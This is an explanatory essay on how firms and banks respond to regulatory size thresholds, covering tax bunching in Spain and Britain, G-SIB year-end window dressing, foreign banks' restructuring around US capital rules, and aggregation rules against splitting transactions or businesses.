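Spain's tax authority has a special unit for firms with more than €6 million in yearly revenue. Firms just above and below this threshold face the same tax schedule and submit the same information, but those above it get much more scrutiny. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) uses the threshold to study how monitoring affects compliance. It finds that firms bunch below the threshold, which is hard to explain unless they have something to hide or simply dislike being audited.

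The bunching is stronger in industries whose sales leave a paper trail. A trail makes lying riskier only if someone checks it. When a firm sells to other businesses, its customers keep the invoices, and a well-staffed unit can match them to the firm's reported sales. Where sales leave no trail, extra inspectors would find little, so firms have less reason to avoid them.

The British case is harder to interpret. A business whose turnover passes a set amount must register for value-added tax (VAT) and charge it on its sales. Liu, Lockwood, Almunia and Tam (2021), in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching*, linked VAT and corporation tax records and found that businesses bunched below the threshold, although almost half of those below it had registered voluntarily. Registering can save money for a business that sells to other businesses, because the business and its customers can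 both reclaim the VAT on what they buy.

The bunching was concentrated among businesses that sell to the public and buy few inputs. These businesses have the most to lose from registering, but their sales are also the least likely to appear in anyone else's records. A hairdresser could stay below the threshold by closing on Fridays or by not reporting some cash sales, and this pattern is consistent with both.

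### What an audit can fix

A regulator that has only the firm's own figure can question it but can't say what the right number is. A research brief from the Cato Institute shows how much difference this makes. Ecuador's tax authority wrote to firms whose declared revenue didn't match information from other sources. Firms raised their declared revenue by almost exactly the amount of the discrepancy when the authority told them what it was, and by much less when it didn't.

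In France the remedy looks easy, because the state already holds the payroll records. Askenazy and colleagues point out that labour inspectors could use them to find firms that break the rules, but hadn't done so. Such checks would bring more works councils, but they might also cause real shrinking, which the French data don't currently show. At the average profits above, a firm that complied would need about 59 employees to earn what it earned with 49, so some firms that now lie about their size might stop hiring instead.

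How firms respond seems to depend on who else has a record of the number, what a false figure costs, and how quickly the firm can change the real one:

| Threshold | Outside record | Risk from a false figure | Speed of real change | Likely main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 50 employees | Payroll records, seldom used | Almost none | Slow | False headcount |
| India, 10 workers | None in the census | Fines or bribes if an inspector notices | Slow | Both |
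| Spain, €6 million in revenue | Returns of customers and suppliers | Lower below the line, where scrutiny is lighter | Moderate | Probably false revenue |
| US banks, $10 billion in assets | Accounts that supervisors examine | High | Fast for securities | Real adjustment |

To prevent misreporting, a penalty has to apply to the number that decides which rules the firm faces. France punished false payroll entries severely, which kept payroll records accurate but didn't make the tax headcount that unions relied on any more accurate. Good records and high penalties discourage lying, but they don't make a firm stay small if it can change its size quickly. For example, a bank can shrink just for the reporting date and truthfully report a low figure.

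## How do the largest banks look smaller at year-end?

The largest banks look smaller mainly by cancelling derivatives contracts and cutting short-term loans backed by securities in December, then rebuilding both in the new year. Regulators and newspaper columnists were already accusing American banks of the practice after the Civil War, according to *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* (Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, 2021). It became more valuable in 2016, when regulators began to phase in a capital surcharge for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs). The surcharge is extra shareholder money that a bank must have available to absorb losses, and it depends largely on the bank's size on one day of the year.

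### How the score works

The Basel Committee, which sets common standards for bank supervisors, calculates a score each year for about 75 of the world's largest banks. Each bank reports 13 indicators in five categories, and each category counts for a fifth of the score:

| Category | Indicators and weights |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) |
| Cross-border activity | Claims (10%), liabilities (10%) |
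| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms (6.67%), debts to them (6.67%), securities issued (6.67%) |
| Substitutability | Assets held for clients (6.67%), payments (6.67%), underwriting (3.33%), trading volume (3.33%) |
| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives (6.67%), assets that are hard to value (6.67%), securities held for trading or sale (6.67%) |

For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for all the banks in the sample. It expresses this share in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, multiplies it by the indicator's weight, and adds up the results for all the indicators. A bank with 1% of the total for every indicator would score 100.

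A bank that scores 130 or more is a G-SIB and needs extra capital worth 1% of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. The surcharge rises to 1.5% at a score of 230, 2% at 330, 2.5% at 430 and 3.5% at 530. Each of these thresholds is called a notch. If a bank with €500 billion in risk-weighted assets goes from 229 to 230, it needs another €2.5 billion of capital.

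The indicators for payments, underwriting and trading volume cover the whole year. The other ten, which carry almost 87% of the weight, measure the bank only on the last day of its financial year. The Basel Committee's *Instructions for the end-2025 G-SIB assessment exercise* (2026) still specify year-end data.

Suppose a bank has a score of 132 and 3% of the world's over-the-counter (privately negotiated) derivatives. Its share is 300 basis points, and 6.67% of that counts toward its score, so derivatives contribute 20 points. If the bank cuts its derivatives by a fifth in December, they contribute only 16 points. Its score falls to 128, and it is no longer a G-SIB. With €400 billion in risk-weighted assets, it has avoided a €4 billion capital requirement, and it can start writing new contracts in January.

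Supervisors may overrule the score and put such a bank on the list anyway, but the Committee expects them to do this only rarely.

### Why derivatives are easy to cut

The score counts the notional amount of derivatives, which is a poor measure of how much a bank could lose. In an interest rate swap on €100 million, one side pays a fixed rate of interest on that sum and the other pays a variable rate. The €100 million is the notional amount, which neither side pays to the other.

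Banks can reduce the notional amount of their swaps through compression. Suppose a bank pays the fixed rate on €100 million in one swap and receives the same rate on €90 million in another, with all other terms equal. It can replace both with a single swap on €10 million. The total notional amount falls from €190 million to €10 million, but the bank still gains or loses the same amount when interest rates move.

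Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020), in *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?*, compared the eight American G-SIBs with other large US banks. In the fourth quarter, which the Federal Reserve uses to set the surcharge, the G-SIBs' over-the-counter derivatives fell by 13.4% relative to the other banks'. None of the other 12 indicators they tested changed by a statistically significant amount.

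The study also uses data on interest rate derivatives going back to 1996 to separate the effect of the surcharge from older seasonal habits. After the surcharge began, the G-SIBs' swaps fell by about a further 10% in the fourth quarter relative to other banks', and their forward contracts by 24%.

European banks seem to use more methods. In *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest*, Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019) estimated quarterly scores for 97 euro area banks from 2014 to 2017. The eight G-SIBs among them lowered their scores by 11.6 points at year-end, mostly by reducing their size, cross-border business and links to other financial firms. Behn and colleagues found no significant fall in derivatives, but they suggest that banks may cut derivatives at the end of every quarter, which comparing quarter-ends would miss. Garcia and colleagues, whose data run to early 2020, did find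 a fall in derivatives at European G-SIBs, which grew over time.

### How much of the December dip comes from the surcharge?

*Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) is the most thorough attempt to separate the surcharge's effect from other causes. It uses confidential quarterly data from 2010 to 2022 on 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions. Together, these banks held about 97% of the world's over-the-counter derivatives.

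They reasoned that a bank just below one of the lines has much more to gain from window dressing than a bank far from any line. So they compared 15 banks that were usually up to 40 points below a line with the other 55, before and after the surcharge began. Until 2016, both groups reduced their derivatives by about 5% at year-end. Afterwards, the banks just below a line cut much more, by over 20% in 2019, while the others' cuts stayed about the same.

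After allowing for size, type of business, capital and country, Naylor and colleagues estimate that the surcharge made banks just below a threshold cut an extra 8% of their derivatives. These banks held €351 trillion in notional amounts, so the extra cut was roughly €30 trillion a year, about 5% of the world total and around half of the year-end contraction. This is much less alarming than it sounds, because a bank can remove billions in notional amounts by compression without changing its risk.

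The €30 trillion figure may also be too high. Naylor and colleagues' formula, as printed, adds the fall before year-end to the recovery after it, then divides by the average of the two neighbouring quarters. A bank that went from 100 to 90 and back to 100 would show a contraction of 20%, although it shrank by only 10%. If they calculated it this way, the true figure is closer to €15 trillion.

The double count in the formula could be a misprint, because the paper also describes a bank scoring minus 100% as having more than doubled its derivatives, which fits a formula without the double count. Three other measures that count the contraction only once put the effect at 6% to 8%, or €21 trillion to €28 trillion. The surcharge's share of the total contraction should be about the same either way, since a double count would inflate both figures.

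The choice of which banks count as "just below" matters more. Naylor and colleagues chose the 40-point range after seeing on a chart which banks cut the most, and this makes a strong result easier to find. They then tried other ranges:

| Banks counted as near a line | Extra year-end cut in derivatives |
|---|---|
| Up to 40 points below | 8% |
| Up to 30 points below | 12% |
| 25 below to 5 above | 8% |
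| 25 below to 25 above | 4%, not significant |
| 20 below to 15 above | None |

The effect weakens as the group includes more banks above a threshold, perhaps because those banks have little reason to shrink at year-end. Naylor and colleagues suggest that a bank just above a threshold may not try to drop below it, because it expects supervisors to put it back in the higher class.

Behn and colleagues found that banks within 20 or 30 points of a line lowered their scores by about 8 points more than other banks in the exercise. The effect was statistically significant only for banks just above the line, but the estimate for those just below was almost the same size, and there were few banks in either group. The result therefore doesn't really contradict the later study's, though it leaves some doubt about which side of the line matters more.

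The effect also faded in 2020 and 2021. Banks in the "just below" group still cut about 5 percentage points more than the others, but the difference was no longer significant. One likely reason is that Naylor and colleagues kept the same banks in each group even as their scores changed. Only seven banks were actually just below a line in 2021, compared with 16 in 2017.

### Shrinking for a few days

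Repos are even easier to cut than derivatives. In a repo, a bank sells a security and agrees to buy it back at a set price, often the next day, so it works like a very short loan with the security as collateral. A bank that wants fewer repos on 31 December can let old ones expire and decline new ones.

European banks' repo volumes fell by 25% in the days before year-end and by 12.5% before the end of other quarters. The banks started cutting them six or seven days before the year-end reporting date, and volumes took more than ten days to recover. These daily figures come from *Window dressing of regulatory metrics* (Bassi, Behn and colleagues, 2023), as reported in *Policy options to address window dressing in the G-SIB framework* (Torstensson and Welz, 2023).

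It is harder to attribute this to the surcharge. Repos count towards several of the 13 indicators, but they also count towards the leverage ratio, a separate capital rule that in the EU uses quarter-end figures. Naylor and colleagues estimate that the surcharge made banks just below a threshold cut repos by an extra 13%, but the result is only significant at the 10% level, and in the raw data the other banks cut repos more. Naylor and colleagues treat their estimate with caution and point out that quarterly data may miss much of what banks do in a market where they can change positions overnight.

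Bassi and colleagues had data on individual transactions. In the last four days of the year, G-SIBs close to a threshold cut the repos that would appear on their year-end balance sheets but maintained those that would not. G-SIBs further from a threshold maintained both. This is what one would expect if banks were managing their scores, but each group had only three banks, so it could be a coincidence.

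### Is December just a quiet month?

Banks' balance sheets may shrink in December because customers prefer to hold cash at year-end, without any attempt by banks to mislead regulators. Kotomin and Winters made this argument in 2006, long before the surcharge existed. Several charges besides the surcharge also depend on year-end figures, including some national bank levies and the contributions that euro area banks pay into a fund for winding up failed banks.

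A quiet December probably explains part of the dip, since banks were already cutting derivatives at year-end before 2016. But it can't easily explain why the dip has grown since then. A cause other than the surcharge would have to reduce activity at year-end, affect mainly the banks just below a surcharge threshold, and begin only when the surcharge did.

National surcharges provide another test. Many large banks also face a surcharge for being important in their own country, and they must meet only the higher of the two. If the national one is higher, lowering its world score doesn't reduce the surcharge a bank must meet. Naylor and colleagues found that such banks cut their derivatives less on average than other banks. Garcia and colleagues found the same pattern in European banks' scores, but had too few of these banks to rule out chance. Customer demand for cash in December would presumably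 affect both kinds of bank, so it wouldn't explain the difference.

A more recent study also supports the idea that banks are responding to the surcharge. Pliszka and Schlam (2025), in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, found in a worldwide sample that G-SIBs cut their year-end exposures about twice as much as other banks and reversed the cuts early the next year. The pattern was strongest among G-SIBs near a threshold or with high surcharges.

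### Banks that escape, and banks that pay for it

Even if customers caused the whole dip, the scores would still be wrong, because they would describe an unusual day. To estimate the effect, Garcia and colleagues recalculated the scores of 32 European banks for other quarters between 2014 and 2020. With those scores, up to 13 banks would have faced higher capital requirements in at least one year. Three would have joined the G-SIB list, and ten would have moved into a higher class. Together, the 13 banks avoided holding about €31 billion in capital, or 0.6% of their risk-weighted assets.

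These figures are estimates because Garcia and colleagues couldn't see what banks outside the EU did between year-ends. In a shorter article on the same research, Garcia, Lewrick and Secnik report that even if banks everywhere had cut sharply in December, 11 European banks would still have belonged in a higher class at least once. The true number may also be higher than 13, because the other quarter-end figures used for comparison were probably window-dressed too.

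The average G-SIB in the sample lowered its score by nearly 20 points at year-end, and some lowered theirs by more than 70. Each class is 100 points wide, so a 20-point drop leaves most banks in the same class, but a 70-point drop would move most of them into a lower one. The banks that were short of capital lowered their scores the most.

When several large banks withdraw at once, their customers have fewer banks to trade with. A pension fund with spare cash in late December may want to lend it through a repo, with a safe government bond as collateral. The banks that usually borrow from it are trying to shrink, so the fund has to accept a lower rate. Torstensson and Welz report that average euro area repo rates fell by 1.5 to 2 percentage points at year-end. They also warn that a shock then would hit a market already short of buyers and sellers.

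When some banks shrink at year-end, other banks' scores rise, because the scores are relative. For example, a bank might have 3% of the world's derivatives and a score of 128. If it changes nothing while every other bank cuts its derivatives by 10%, its share rises to 3.3% and its score to just over 130, which makes it a G-SIB even though it hasn't grown. Banks that mostly lend to households and companies are more exposed to this, because they can't cancel their loans temporarily at year-end.

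A bank that expects its rivals to window-dress therefore has a reason to do the same, to keep its score from rising. If all banks cut by the same proportion, no score changes, but customers still lose access to the market for a few days. Torstensson and Welz recommend replacing the snapshots with averages, ideally of daily figures, so that shrinking for a few days would barely lower a bank's score.

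## How did foreign banks reorganise to avoid US capital rules?

Barclays and Deutsche Bank avoided US capital rules by each moving a small American bank out of a much larger American holding company. The rules applied to companies that owned a bank, so after the move the large company no longer had to meet them, and neither group had to shrink. The Federal Reserve closed this loophole with a new rule in 2014, and foreign banks then moved some of their assets to places the new rule didn't cover.

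### Branches, subsidiaries and holding companies

A foreign bank can do business in the US through a branch, which is an office of the foreign bank itself, or through a subsidiary, which is a separate US company that it owns. The US Government Accountability Office's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2012) counted 246 branches and similar offices in September 2011, with $2.2 trillion in assets. Foreign banks owned 50 US subsidiary banks, with about $1 trillion in assets. Many foreign banks also own a US broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for itself and its customers.

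Foreign banks often put their US subsidiaries under a US holding company. Regulators call this an intermediate holding company because it sits between the subsidiaries and the foreign parent. If the holding company owns a bank, it is normally a bank holding company, and the Federal Reserve's capital rules apply to everything it owns.

| Legal form | Separate from the foreign parent? | US capital rules |
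|---|---|---|
| Branch | No | None of its own |
| Subsidiary bank | Yes | Bank rules |
| Broker-dealer | Yes | Securities rules |
| Bank holding company | Yes | Bank rules on everything below it |

Suppose a holding company owns a bank with $20 billion in assets and a broker-dealer with $300 billion, and must have capital worth 4% of the total, or $12.8 billion. If its foreign parent moves the bank into a separate holding company, that new company needs only $0.8 billion. The original holding company no longer owns a bank, so the requirement no longer applies to it. The broker-dealer still has to meet its own regulator's capital rules, but the group's requirement at the holding company level falls by $12 billion.

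### The exemption and its end

In January 2001 the Federal Reserve's supervisory letter SR 01-01 exempted some foreign-owned holding companies from its capital guidelines, so for ten years foreign banks had no need to reorganise. To qualify, the foreign parent and its US banks had to be well capitalised and well managed. The Federal Reserve reasoned that American groups held their capital in the top company rather than in each holding company below it, so foreign groups should be able to do the same.

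According to GAO, only six of about 50 foreign-owned holding companies ever relied on the exemption. But those six generally operated with less capital than their competitors, and one had negative capital by the regulators' measure.

The Collins Amendment, section 171 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, withdrew the exemption. It gave these companies until July 2015 to meet capital standards at least as strict as those for insured US banks. The companies could raise capital, sell risky assets, leave US banking, or stop being bank holding companies.

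### Barclays moves its card bank

Barclays reorganised within months. Institutional Investor's *Foreign Banks Look to Skirt U.S. Capital Requirements*, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, put the capital ratio of Barclays' US unit at 1.37%, against a required 4%. Barclays would have had to inject $12 billion into the unit to meet the requirement.

GAO describes a reorganisation in autumn 2010 that fits Barclays, though it doesn't name the bank. The foreign parent deregistered its main US holding company as a bank holding company. It put its small US bank under one holding company and left the broker-dealer and other businesses under another that owned no bank.

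Barclays' own documents match this account. Barclays Capital's *Audited Consolidated Statement of Financial Condition* (2010) lists Barclays Group US as the broker-dealer's sole owner in December 2010. In a 2012 letter to regulators on Barclays' behalf, Drexler wrote that Barclays' Delaware bank, which mainly issued credit cards, belonged to Barclays Delaware Holdings, a separate company that the Federal Reserve regulated.

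The reorganisation avoided the capital rules because the card bank and the broker-dealer no longer shared a US holding company. Institutional Investor attributes this instead to the card business having a different regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Drexler's letter suggests otherwise, since the Federal Reserve still regulated the card bank's owner.

### Deutsche Bank does the same with Taunus

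Deutsche Bank's main US holding company, Taunus Corporation, had $373 billion in assets, while its banking unit had only about $18 billion in deposits, according to Institutional Investor's *Deutsche Plans U.S. Unit Overhaul*. In 2010, Deutsche Bank showed the Federal Reserve a plan to move the banking unit, Deutsche Bank Trust Corporation, out of Taunus and directly under the German parent. The investment bank would stay in Taunus.

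Taunus gave up its status as a bank holding company on 1 February 2012. Taylor's March 2012 Reuters report, *Deutsche Bank changes legal status of US unit*, cites Deutsche Bank's annual report for the date. American Banker's *Europe's Dodd-Frank Disdain Adds Ammo to Detractors* gives the same date.

Fortune's *European banks try to get around Dodd-Frank* (2012) estimated that the change could save Deutsche Bank from adding $20 billion in capital to its US subsidiary, Taunus. GAO gives a similar figure for one of four unnamed exempt companies, which may be Taunus. At the end of 2010, that company's capital was $21.5 billion short of the minimum share of total assets and $31.6 billion short of 5%, which fits a 3% minimum and about $505 billion in assets. It was also $14.2 billion short of 8% of risk-weighted assets and $16.2 billion short of 10%, which implies about $100 billion in risk-weighted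 assets and capital of about minus $6 billion. Like Taunus, the company had a broker-dealer much larger than its lending business. But $505 billion is well above the $373 billion in assets reported for Taunus, so the match is uncertain.

The other three exempt companies needed only $3.2 billion between them to meet the minimum. They told GAO they were considering ordinary remedies, such as raising capital or holding fewer risky assets, though one also mentioned restructuring. At the fourth, US loans made up only 11% of assets, and GAO thought it unlikely to remain a bank holding company. The break-even arithmetic for a threshold would predict this, because the fourth company would have needed far more capital for the sake of a small bank.

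Little else changed at Deutsche Bank. Fortune reported that the bank still had more than $350 billion in assets and 8,500 employees in the US, and that the ban on banks trading for their own profit still seemed to apply to it. Its US bank still had to meet US capital rules.

### Was the capital already at the parent?

The banks argued that they already had the capital in Europe. A large bank's home supervisor checks that the whole group has enough, and moving some of it to an American holding company does not increase the total. A banking source quoted in Risk.net's *Deutsche restructures Taunus to avoid unnecessary capital movement* said the holding company "would have no use for the capital".

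This is a serious argument, and the Federal Reserve itself had accepted it in 2001. Its officials told GAO that leaving capital with the parent met international standards for dividing supervision between home and host countries. Keeping capital in one place also means a bank needs less of it. If a bank has units in two countries that could each lose $10 billion but rarely do so at the same time, $12 billion at the parent may be enough. If each country requires $10 billion locally, the bank needs $20 billion.

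The arrangement depends on the parent sending money when the unit needs it. Fortune reported fears that a parent in trouble might be unable or unwilling to do so, or that its home regulator might stop it. The Federal Reserve had already lent billions of dollars to Deutsche Bank and other foreign banks during the financial crisis. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, the Federal Reserve acknowledged that no foreign bank's failure had destabilised the US, but worried that units without their own capital or ready cash would be more fragile in the next crisis.

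The reorganisations did little harm to depositors in the American banks. Those banks no longer shared a holding company with a thinly capitalised broker-dealer, and Taylor points out that US regulators could now demand money for Deutsche Bank's US bank directly from its parent in Frankfurt. The remaining danger was that the broker-dealer might fail and damage the markets it traded in. Deutsche Bank's change arguably met the purpose of the Collins Amendment if that purpose was to protect insured banks, but it didn't if the purpose was to protect the financial system.

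### The intermediate holding company rule

Michael Barr, a former Treasury official who had helped write the Dodd-Frank Act, told Fortune that regulators had expected foreign banks to find ways around parts of it. The Act therefore let the Federal Reserve impose capital requirements on foreign banks that had no US bank holding company. But the requirements didn't apply automatically, so the Federal Reserve had to write a rule.

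The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies and Foreign Banking Organizations* (2014) requires a foreign bank with at least $50 billion in assets worldwide and $50 billion in US subsidiaries to put those subsidiaries under one US intermediate holding company. That company must meet much the same standards for capital, liquidity and stress tests as a large American bank holding company, even if it owns no bank. According to Federal Financial Analytics' *Analysis of the U.S. Prudential Rules for Foreign Banking Organizations*, the requirement was partly meant to prevent reorganisations like those that followed Dodd-Frank.

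The Federal Reserve proposed a $10 billion threshold in 2012 but raised it to $50 billion after many commenters argued that smaller US operations posed no risk to the financial system. It also used a four-quarter average, so a bank could not avoid the rule by shrinking for one reporting date. Foreign banks had until July 2016 to set up the company and another year to move the last subsidiaries into it.

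Moving a bank from one US holding company to another was now pointless, since both would end up under the same US parent. By 2018, Barclays' Delaware bank and its broker-dealer were again under one company, Barclays US LLC (Federal Reserve, 2018).

The rule excluded branches from its capital requirements and did not count them toward the $50 billion threshold. A branch is legally part of the foreign bank, so it has no shares of its own and no separate capital to regulate. The Federal Reserve relied instead on the parent's home-country capital rules, provided they met international standards. It set some requirements for the branches of large foreign banks, such as holding enough ready cash for 14 days, but these were lighter than the rules for subsidiaries. Yet branches can borrow from the Federal Reserve on the same terms as American banks.

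### Where the assets went next

Some foreign banks kept their US subsidiaries below $50 billion, the threshold for having to form an intermediate holding company. In 2014 the Federal Reserve listed 17 banks that might need one, and five of them ended up small enough not to. *The new US intermediate holding companies* (Kreicher and McCauley, Bank for International Settlements, 2018) reports that Société Générale still had more than $50 billion in US subsidiaries in June 2015 but fell below the threshold by the end of the year. Royal Bank of Scotland also stayed below it, but had already promised its main owner, the British Treasury, that it would shrink.

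Deutsche Bank shrank its US subsidiaries but stayed well above the threshold. Its old US holding company, Taunus, had $355 billion in assets at the end of 2011, and the new one had $203 billion in September 2016.

Kreicher and McCauley compared banks that had to create a holding company with banks that already had one and were used to US capital rules:

| | New holding companies | Existing holding companies |
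|---|---|---|
| Holding companies' assets, September 2016 to September 2017 | −10% | No change |
| Assets of the same banks' US branches, end of 2015 to September 2017 | +16% | +6% |
| Share of home-country banks' US claims booked from abroad, 2014 to September 2017 | 24% to 33% | 43% to 45% |

If the branches in the first group had grown only as fast as those in the second, they would have had $58 billion less in assets.

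Paligorova and Temesvary found the same shift in quarterly reports that list each bank's branches and subsidiaries separately (*Foreign banks' asset reallocation in response to the introduction of the Intermediate*, Federal Reserve staff study, 2021).

 

In a comparison of 14 banks from the end of 2014 to early 2018, those that needed a new holding company increased their branch assets by about 27% more than the others and cut their subsidiaries' assets by about 20% more. (Both figures are log differences. The branch figure is just over 30% in ordinary percentage terms.) The banks mostly moved securities dealing and repos, along with some loans.

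Both comparisons are imperfect. The banks with new holding companies were mostly trading firms, while the others did more ordinary lending, so the two groups might have diverged anyway. With only 14 banks, the fall in subsidiaries' assets is statistically significant only at the 10% level. But the banks began moving assets shortly before the rule took effect, and the same shift appears in two kinds of data, so the rule probably caused much of it.

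The new holding companies also kept shrinking when they were well above $50 billion. Credit Suisse's holding company lost $84 billion in assets in 2017, or 37%, according to Risk.net's *Foreign bank IHCs shed US assets in 2017*. The capital requirement can explain this even though the threshold can't. A bank above the threshold needs more US capital for each extra dollar in its US subsidiaries, so it gains by moving assets out of them, however large it is.

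Still, far fewer assets escaped the rules this time. Deutsche Bank had taken all of Taunus out of the capital rules for bank holding companies by changing the owner of one small bank. Moving assets to a branch means rebooking them one by one or sending new business there, and Kreicher and McCauley presume that operational, accounting and legal obstacles limited such moves. Their figures imply that the new holding companies still had around $900 billion in assets under US capital rules in late 2017. Firms can easily avoid a rule that depends on legal form if that form is easy to change, and the 2014 rule made changing it harder.

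The whole foreign bank backs its US branches, because their debts are the parent's own. But if the parent fails, the branches have no separate American capital to absorb the losses, and Paligorova and Temesvary warn that US regulators have limited oversight of these growing branches.

When the Federal Reserve revised its rules for foreign banks in 2019, it proposed looking at a bank's whole US business, partly to reduce the incentive to move assets into branches. It kept the $50 billion threshold. GlobalCapital's *Fed dodges branch question with new foreign bank rules* reported that the Fed avoided deciding whether branches should face new capital and liquidity rules of their own.

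## Can rules on common control stop firms from splitting themselves up?

Rules on common control can stop the simplest kind of split, in which one owner divides a business between two companies and keeps both. They work less well when the companies have different owners but depend on each other. Regulators then have to decide how much influence makes two firms count as one, and judges in Britain and the US have overruled some of their decisions.

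### One business of 90, two companies of 45

Suppose a rule applies to companies with sales above 50, and complying costs 8 a year. A company with sales of 90 moves half its business into a second company with the same owner. Each company now has sales of 45, so neither has to comply. If the second company costs 2 a year to run, the owner saves 6 a year. An aggregation rule combines the two companies' sales, so the total is 90 again and the rule applies. The owner then pays 8 to comply and another 2 to run a second company that no longer serves a purpose.

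The rule has to define which companies belong together. If the test is majority ownership, someone who owns two companies can sell 60% of one to a friend. A contract might still let the original owner set that company's prices and choose its managers, so some rules group companies that the same person has the power to direct, whoever owns them. This still wouldn't cover two independent owners who divide customers between their companies so that neither passes the threshold of 50, unless the rule also applied to firms that act in concert.

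Legislators also have to decide which sales to add together. Adding all the sales of related companies is simple, but it may combine unlike businesses, such as a bakery and a garage. Adding only similar sales gives owners a reason to describe their businesses as different. If sales are counted by calendar year, a company can also split a large sale between December and January to stay under the threshold.

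Finally, the reason for the split may or may not matter. If it doesn't, the rule could join two sisters who have always run separate shops. If only deliberate avoidance counts, the authority has to prove what the owner was trying to do. Five existing rules make these choices differently:

| Rule | What joins the parts | What counts towards the threshold | Does purpose matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cash reports | One person splitting a transaction | Cash | Yes |
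| US merger notification | The same ultimate parent | Size of the deal and sometimes of the parties | Only under a separate avoidance rule |
| UK value-added tax | Financial, economic and organisational links | Taxable sales | No proof of motive needed |
| US air pollution permits | Common control, adjacent sites and the same industry | Tons of pollutant a year | Not in the basic test |
| EU Digital Markets Act | One company splitting its services | User numbers and other measures of size | Yes, for the ban on splitting |

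### Cash below $10,000

US banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A criminal with $50,000 could avoid the report by making six smaller deposits, so in 1986 Congress made it an offence to split up a transaction for this purpose, which lawyers call structuring.

Prosecutors seemed to have an easy case against Waldemar Ratzlaf in *Ratzlaf v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1994. In October 1988 Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack on credit at a Reno casino, and he returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report a cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check for the whole debt without reporting it. It then sent him to nearby banks in a limousine with an employee. The banks also had to report cash transactions above $10,000, so he bought several checks, each for less than that amount and from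 a different bank.

Ratzlaf admitted that he wanted to avoid the reports, but he still won because the law punished people who broke it "willfully". The Court decided, with four justices dissenting, that this meant prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. Congress responded by deleting "willfully" from the structuring law, according to Williams in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes*. Under the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, prosecutors still have to prove that a person split the cash "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements". The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison, but rises to ten if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

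The offence covers transactions spread over several banks. This matters because no single bank could have added up Ratzlaf's checks.

### Whose size counts in a merger?

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the US antitrust agencies before certain mergers. For mid-sized deals, the duty depends partly on how big the parties are. A large company can't avoid it by buying through a small subsidiary, because the Federal Trade Commission treats "an ultimate parent entity and all entities which it controls directly or indirectly" as one person. Companies that belong to the same foreign state are an exception and count separately.

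The test is weaker when several investors share a company. In 2005, funds linked to two groups planned to use a new company to buy a business worth between $53.1 million and $212.3 million. If nobody controlled the new company, it would be its own ultimate parent and too small to meet the $10.7 million size test. In reply to a query, the FTC's staff (2005) agreed that it was its own parent, so the size of the groups behind it didn't count. The staff saw no avoidance in the arrangement.

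The FTC has repeatedly had to fix its definition of control. FTC (1987) changed it for partnerships and other entities without voting shares. In 2005 the agency revised it again, aiming to treat all legal forms as consistently as possible.

Under a general rule against avoidance, the agencies also disregard any device that companies use to avoid notification, and apply the law to "the substance of the transaction", as quoted in *The FTC Explains How It Determines Whether a Transaction Is Structured*. In March 2026, US senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suggested that the chipmaker Nvidia may have broken this rule in a deal with Groq, a smaller maker of AI chips. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) explains that Nvidia took a nonexclusive licence to Groq's technology and agreed to hire Groq's key employees, instead of buying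 its shares or assets. Nvidia apparently didn't notify the agencies.

The senators' letter is only an accusation. To establish a breach, the agencies would have to show that Nvidia chose this structure to avoid notification, but a company that mainly wants the technology and the engineers might choose the same structure.

### Laundrettes and married couples

Splitting a business is another way to stay below the British VAT threshold. TaxationWeb's *Separation of Business Activities* describes a set of laundrettes that each traded below the threshold, so none paid VAT. Parliament strengthened the tax authority's powers against such arrangements in 1997.

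HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) can now direct that separate businesses count as one. Its staff consider whether the people involved are "closely bound to one another by financial, economic and organisational links", according to the internal manual *VAT Single Entity and Disaggregation*. They also have to show that each person makes taxable sales, that those sales are part of a wider activity, and that the whole activity is large enough to require VAT registration. These conditions don't require HMRC to prove why the owners separated the businesses.

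HMRC can still lose these cases. Sherwin Currid's *VAT disaggregation* describes a Mr Caton, whose wife opened a restaurant next door to his business. HMRC issued a tax assessment and penalties, relying on small details such as the couple ordering from the same wholesalers. But the two businesses had different customers and employed their staff separately. The judge decided that they had always been independent businesses, run by people who happened to be married.

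Even when HMRC wins, a direction can apply only from a current or future date, according to Monahans' *VAT & Disaggregation* (2019). In a case about a married couple's hair and beauty salon, published by BAILII (2006), officials issued the direction on 11 July 2005 and required registration from 10 August. The owner in the earlier example, who gains 6 a year from splitting, would keep 30 if HMRC issued the direction after five years.

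The risk is much greater if HMRC can show that the same person ran both businesses all along, because it can then backdate the registration by up to 20 years. Owners therefore have good reason to make a separation real, or at least to make it look real.

### When is a factory one source of pollution?

Under the US Clean Air Act, a plant that emits, or could emit, at least 100 tons of a pollutant a year generally needs a federal operating permit. Regulators add together the emissions of several facilities only if the facilities are under common control, on contiguous or adjacent land, and in the same industrial group. The law firm Williams Mullen points out that a facility that is below the limits for new construction on its own may need costly pollution controls when regulators add its neighbour's emissions.

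The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lost a case on the meaning of "adjacent" in the Sixth Circuit's *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. United States EPA* (2012). Summit owned a Michigan plant that cleaned natural gas, and about 100 wells between 500 feet and eight miles away. The plant's emissions were just under the threshold of 100 tons a year, and adding the sulfur dioxide from any one well would have put it over. The EPA argued that the plant and wells were adjacent because they worked together to make one product. Two of the three judges held that "adjacent" means physically near, and told the EPA to reassess the sites on that basis.

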